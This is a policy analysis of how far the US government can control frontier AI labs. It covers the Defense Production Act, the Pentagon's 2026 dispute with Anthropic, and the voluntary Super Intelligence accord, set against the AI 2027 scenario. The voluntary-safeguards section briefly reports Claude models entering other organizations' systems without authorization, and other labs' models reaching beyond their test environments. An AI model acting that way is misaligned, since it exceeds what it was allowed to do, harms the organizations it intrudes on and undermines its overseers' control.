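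The 34% estimate is too uncertain to rely on heavily. The average 90% confidence interval ran from 11% to 61%, and the discussion barely changed anyone's mind, since participants' first estimates explained about 90% of the variation in their final ones. With only eleven participants, the gap between experts and forecasters could also be due to who happened to attend. The estimates for the different forms seem more useful because they are based on the government's need for the companies' cooperation, which does not depend on exactly how likely a government-led project is.

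### Shares in the companies

The government can also become a part-owner without taking charge. Under a deal made in August 2025, it took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, paying with grants the company had expected to receive anyway. In 2026 the administration showed interest in stakes in AI companies, and OpenAI reportedly held talks about a 5% stake. Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for 50% public ownership remained a proposal.

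A small stake gives the government very little control by itself. Intel announced that the government would have no seat on its board and would vote with the board on most matters. On similar terms, a 5% stake in OpenAI would give the public some of the profits but give officials no say in which models the company trains or releases. The stake might make officials more reluctant to slow the company down, because the government would lose money if the share price fell.

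The rights attached to a share can matter more than the size of the holding. When Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the US government received a single "golden share" that lets the President veto certain decisions, such as moving the company's headquarters. A similar veto over training runs would give the government more power over a frontier lab than an ordinary 10% stake would. With half of the voting shares, however, the government could block any decision that needed a majority of shareholders, although it would need at least one more vote to choose the board alone.

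## What the government can compel, and what it has tried

In AI 2027, the President turns to the Defense Production Act (DPA) for what he cannot get from OpenBrain's rivals by contract. Congress passed the law during the Korean War, with steel mills and tank factories in mind. In February 2026, the Defense Department threatened to use it against a real frontier lab. The dispute that followed is the best evidence so far of what the government can force such a company to do and what officials want from one.

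### What the Defense Production Act allows

The law, as published on GovInfo, gives the President two powers over production. He can require a company to fill defense orders before any others, and to accept those orders if he finds it can fill them. He can also "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defense requires. A separate part lets him demand information.

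The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that presidents have used these powers unevenly. Priority orders are routine, even for software. For a frontier lab, such an order would move the Pentagon to the front of the queue for the same model that other customers get. President Biden used the power to gather information to make AI companies report on their training runs and safety tests, under an order since rescinded. The allocation power is the broadest and the least tested. The government used it to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War but has seldom used it since, so courts have had few chances to set its limits.

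It is unclear whether the President could order a lab to make something it does not already sell. Some agencies believe he can. James Baker, a former military appeals judge, objects that Congress should have said so plainly in the law if it meant to give him this power. Regulations normally let a company turn down an order for something it does not supply, although the Commerce Department can direct otherwise. Judges have also become wary of officials who claim vast powers under ambiguous laws, and the Supreme Court struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs partly for that reason.

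A demand for an existing model without its contractual limits is a borderline case. The government could argue that the model is the same and only the terms of sale have changed, while the lab could argue that the limits are part of the service and that it offers nobody a version without them. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favors the government. An order to retrain the model would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Such an order might also violate the First Amendment by forcing the company to express values it rejects.

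None of these powers clearly lets the President take ownership of a company. In April 1952, when the DPA was already in force, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. He relied on his general powers as President, and the Supreme Court ruled eight weeks later that he needed authority from Congress. Fully nationalizing an unwilling lab would probably require a new law.

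The DPA is also temporary. Congress keeps renewing it for short periods, such as from September 30, 2025 to January 30, 2026 (Holland & Knight, 2025). It now expires on December 11, 2026, under a set of extensions that accompanied a stopgap budget (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). The President signed the budget in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

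Trump uses the Defense Production Act readily. He invoked it in June to replenish munitions after the conflict with Iran (The National, *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies*, 2026) and in October to expand petroleum capacity (EconoTimes, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity*, 2026). Congress will probably renew the act again, but the November 2027 deal in AI 2027's slowdown ending depends on that renewal.

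### The transfer of computing power

AI 2027's plan to move computing power from the trailing companies to OpenBrain has a better legal basis than an order to retrain a model would. Computing power is a scarce input that already exists, like copper in the 1950s, and the statute mentions facilities by name. If OpenBrain were working for the Defense Department, the President could plausibly order its rivals to run OpenBrain's jobs before their own, which would give OpenBrain the use of their machines without ownership.

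Other parts of the deal are more doubtful. The rivals in the slowdown ending permanently sell most of their computing power and close their AGI projects, which goes well beyond giving a defense order priority. The President would also struggle to make the rivals' researchers work for OpenBrain, because the statute excludes "contracts of employment" from priority orders.

Kokotajlo and colleagues therefore seem right that the plan would be a nightmare without the rival chief executives' cooperation. A company that resisted would probably obey under protest, because refusing a DPA order can be a crime, and would immediately ask a judge to suspend it. Rozenshtein notes that judges sometimes grant such requests within days. In the scenario, DeepCent is catching up by then, so even a few weeks' suspension could defeat the purpose of the transfer.

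The DPA could still help the President get the rivals' consent. Baker points out that officials can sometimes get what they want merely because the law might be on their side. Executives who expected to lose in court, or to win too late, might prefer to negotiate. AI 2027's deal is believable as a bargain that the companies strike under threat, but much less so as something the President could order.

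### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Defense Department made formal agreements with frontier labs more than a year before AI 2027 expected it to. In the summer of 2025, it awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's was an Other Transaction Authority agreement, the same flexible type that AI 2027 tentatively chose for OpenBrain's contract in late 2026. By May 2026, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the department had agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on classified networks. It has therefore spread its contracts across the industry, whereas in the scenario it commits to one company.

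Like the government in AI 2027, the Pentagon tried to change its contract with an AI lab, in this case Anthropic, but it wanted fewer restrictions. The contract barred the military from using Anthropic's model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, limits the Pentagon had originally accepted. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all of the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. The American Security Project, a think tank, links the dispute to reports that the military used Claude in its January operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela.

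Hegseth met Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on February 24 and gave him until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the meeting, that the government threatened either to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk or to invoke the DPA and use the company's software without its agreement. Rozenshtein found the two threats hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to the military and the second that it is essential. An expert quoted in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* said the government had never used the DPA to dictate a company's terms of service.

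After Anthropic refused, the government labeled the company a supply chain risk instead of invoking the DPA, and Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Claude. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. The law firm Jones Walker called the result "a procurement blacklist". The newsletter Popular AI reports in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026) that the Pentagon also told military contractors they could not do even unrelated business with Anthropic.

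Anthropic sued in March, and the courts have since ruled once in its favor and once against it. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticizing the government. The Associated Press story *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (ABC News, 2026) reports her finding that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" and had no real basis for believing that it would sabotage its model. Her final order permanently blocks the measures challenged in that case, but the Pentagon can still stop buying Claude.

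The second case concerned a separate label, under a 2018 law on supply chain security, that bars the military and its contractors from using Claude. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld it by two votes to one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that relying on Claude was a security risk, and left it to the President and Hegseth to balance the competing risks. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

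The administration was willing to coerce a leading lab early. Hegseth made his threats six weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the model that alarmed Washington. Measured by AI capability, that is much earlier than anything comparable in AI 2027, where the government never threatens OpenBrain this way.

But the Pentagon mainly wanted fuller access to Claude. Critics of AI 2027 expect officials to take control because AI frightens them, whereas the Pentagon complained that Claude would not do enough. The appeals court noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once blocked tasks that government users requested. The Pentagon did describe this as a security risk, and a military can reasonably worry about a supplier that can limit its tools, but that is different from fearing the loss of control over a superintelligence. Concern about danger did motivate the brief ban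 on foreign users in June.

The motive may matter less for predicting how much control the government will eventually have. Government lawyers argued in Lin's court that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. An official who believed that and needed the best model might want a say in how the company trains it, so a demand for access could become a demand for control over development.

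In this case, though, the government excluded Anthropic, which it could do because other labs were willing to take the company's place. If one lab had been as far ahead as OpenBrain, a ban would have deprived the military of its best model, and using the DPA might have looked more attractive. The Pentagon's behavior toward Anthropic is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat a company with no close rivals.

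### Voluntary safeguards

The administration has mostly relied on voluntary promises to address the risks from the models themselves. On June 2, Trump signed an executive order that directs agencies to set up a voluntary system through which developers can give the government access to new models before release. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) called it the administration's most significant step toward federal oversight of AI. But the order explicitly claims no authority to require licenses or advance approval, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

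Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the system works because its details are confidential. In September, a group of advocates asked Trump to publish them (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Even so, the system gives officials a regular way to see several companies' models early, whereas in AI 2027 they depend on OpenBrain choosing to brief them.

On September 29, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and an internal team should check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor should then assess the controls, and an independent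 board committee should oversee the whole arrangement. Companies should also make sure their models do not hack into other systems in unintended ways.

Before the accord, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organizations' systems without authorization, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", rather than imposing the inspectors or compulsory tests that a critic of AI 2027 might have expected. Amodei called the accord only "a start".

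The accord originally had no deadlines. On December 3, the companies agreed to some with the administration's AI task force, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. By December 31, each company should form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce the technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls should be in place by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then.

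All of this remains voluntary. The companies hire their own auditors, who have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The accord mentions that laws or regulations might eventually make sense, but it creates no new legal requirements. The task force may not push for any, since part of its purpose appears to be preventing too much regulation (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*).

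The accord gives officials no vote on the board committees, though these might look like an early version of AI 2027's Oversight Committee. The company still decides whether to keep using a suspect model. The government has started to organize oversight about a year earlier than in the scenario, but it has not given itself any power to overrule a lab.

### Whether Congress and the courts matter

AI 2027 assumes that Congress and the courts are too slow and deferential to stop OpenBrain. So far, this looks mostly right about Congress. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. The bill had not become law when the magazine Reason wrote about it in November.

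Congress also passed up an easier opportunity to settle whether the President can use the DPA to rewrite a lab's contract. The day after Hegseth threatened Anthropic, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim accused the administration of turning the DPA into a tool "to extort American companies", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). Less than six months later, the Senate voted to extend the law, changing only its expiry date. Congress can revisit the question when the law next comes up for renewal.

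The courts have mattered more than AI 2027 suggests. Judge Lin first temporarily blocked the government's measures, then ruled against the President, who had personally ordered agencies to drop Anthropic. The appeals court was much more deferential, as AI 2027 would predict. Anthropic still bears a serious penalty, but a smaller one than the administration tried to impose.

The slowness of the courts is a bigger problem. Lin's final ruling came six months after the government labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk. At that pace, a dispute that began in the scenario's August 2027, when the White House grasps what is happening, would get a final ruling in February 2028, two months after superintelligence. Only a temporary order could arrive in time to matter.

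Courts can also intervene only if someone sues. OpenBrain has little reason to sue because the government protects it, and in the slowdown ending the rival companies agree not to. Courts are most likely to obstruct a government that moves early against a company that resists, which is roughly what critics of AI 2027 expect. Anthropic won a permanent court order over a blacklist, and an attempt to take over the company in 2026 would have been far more vulnerable to a legal challenge.
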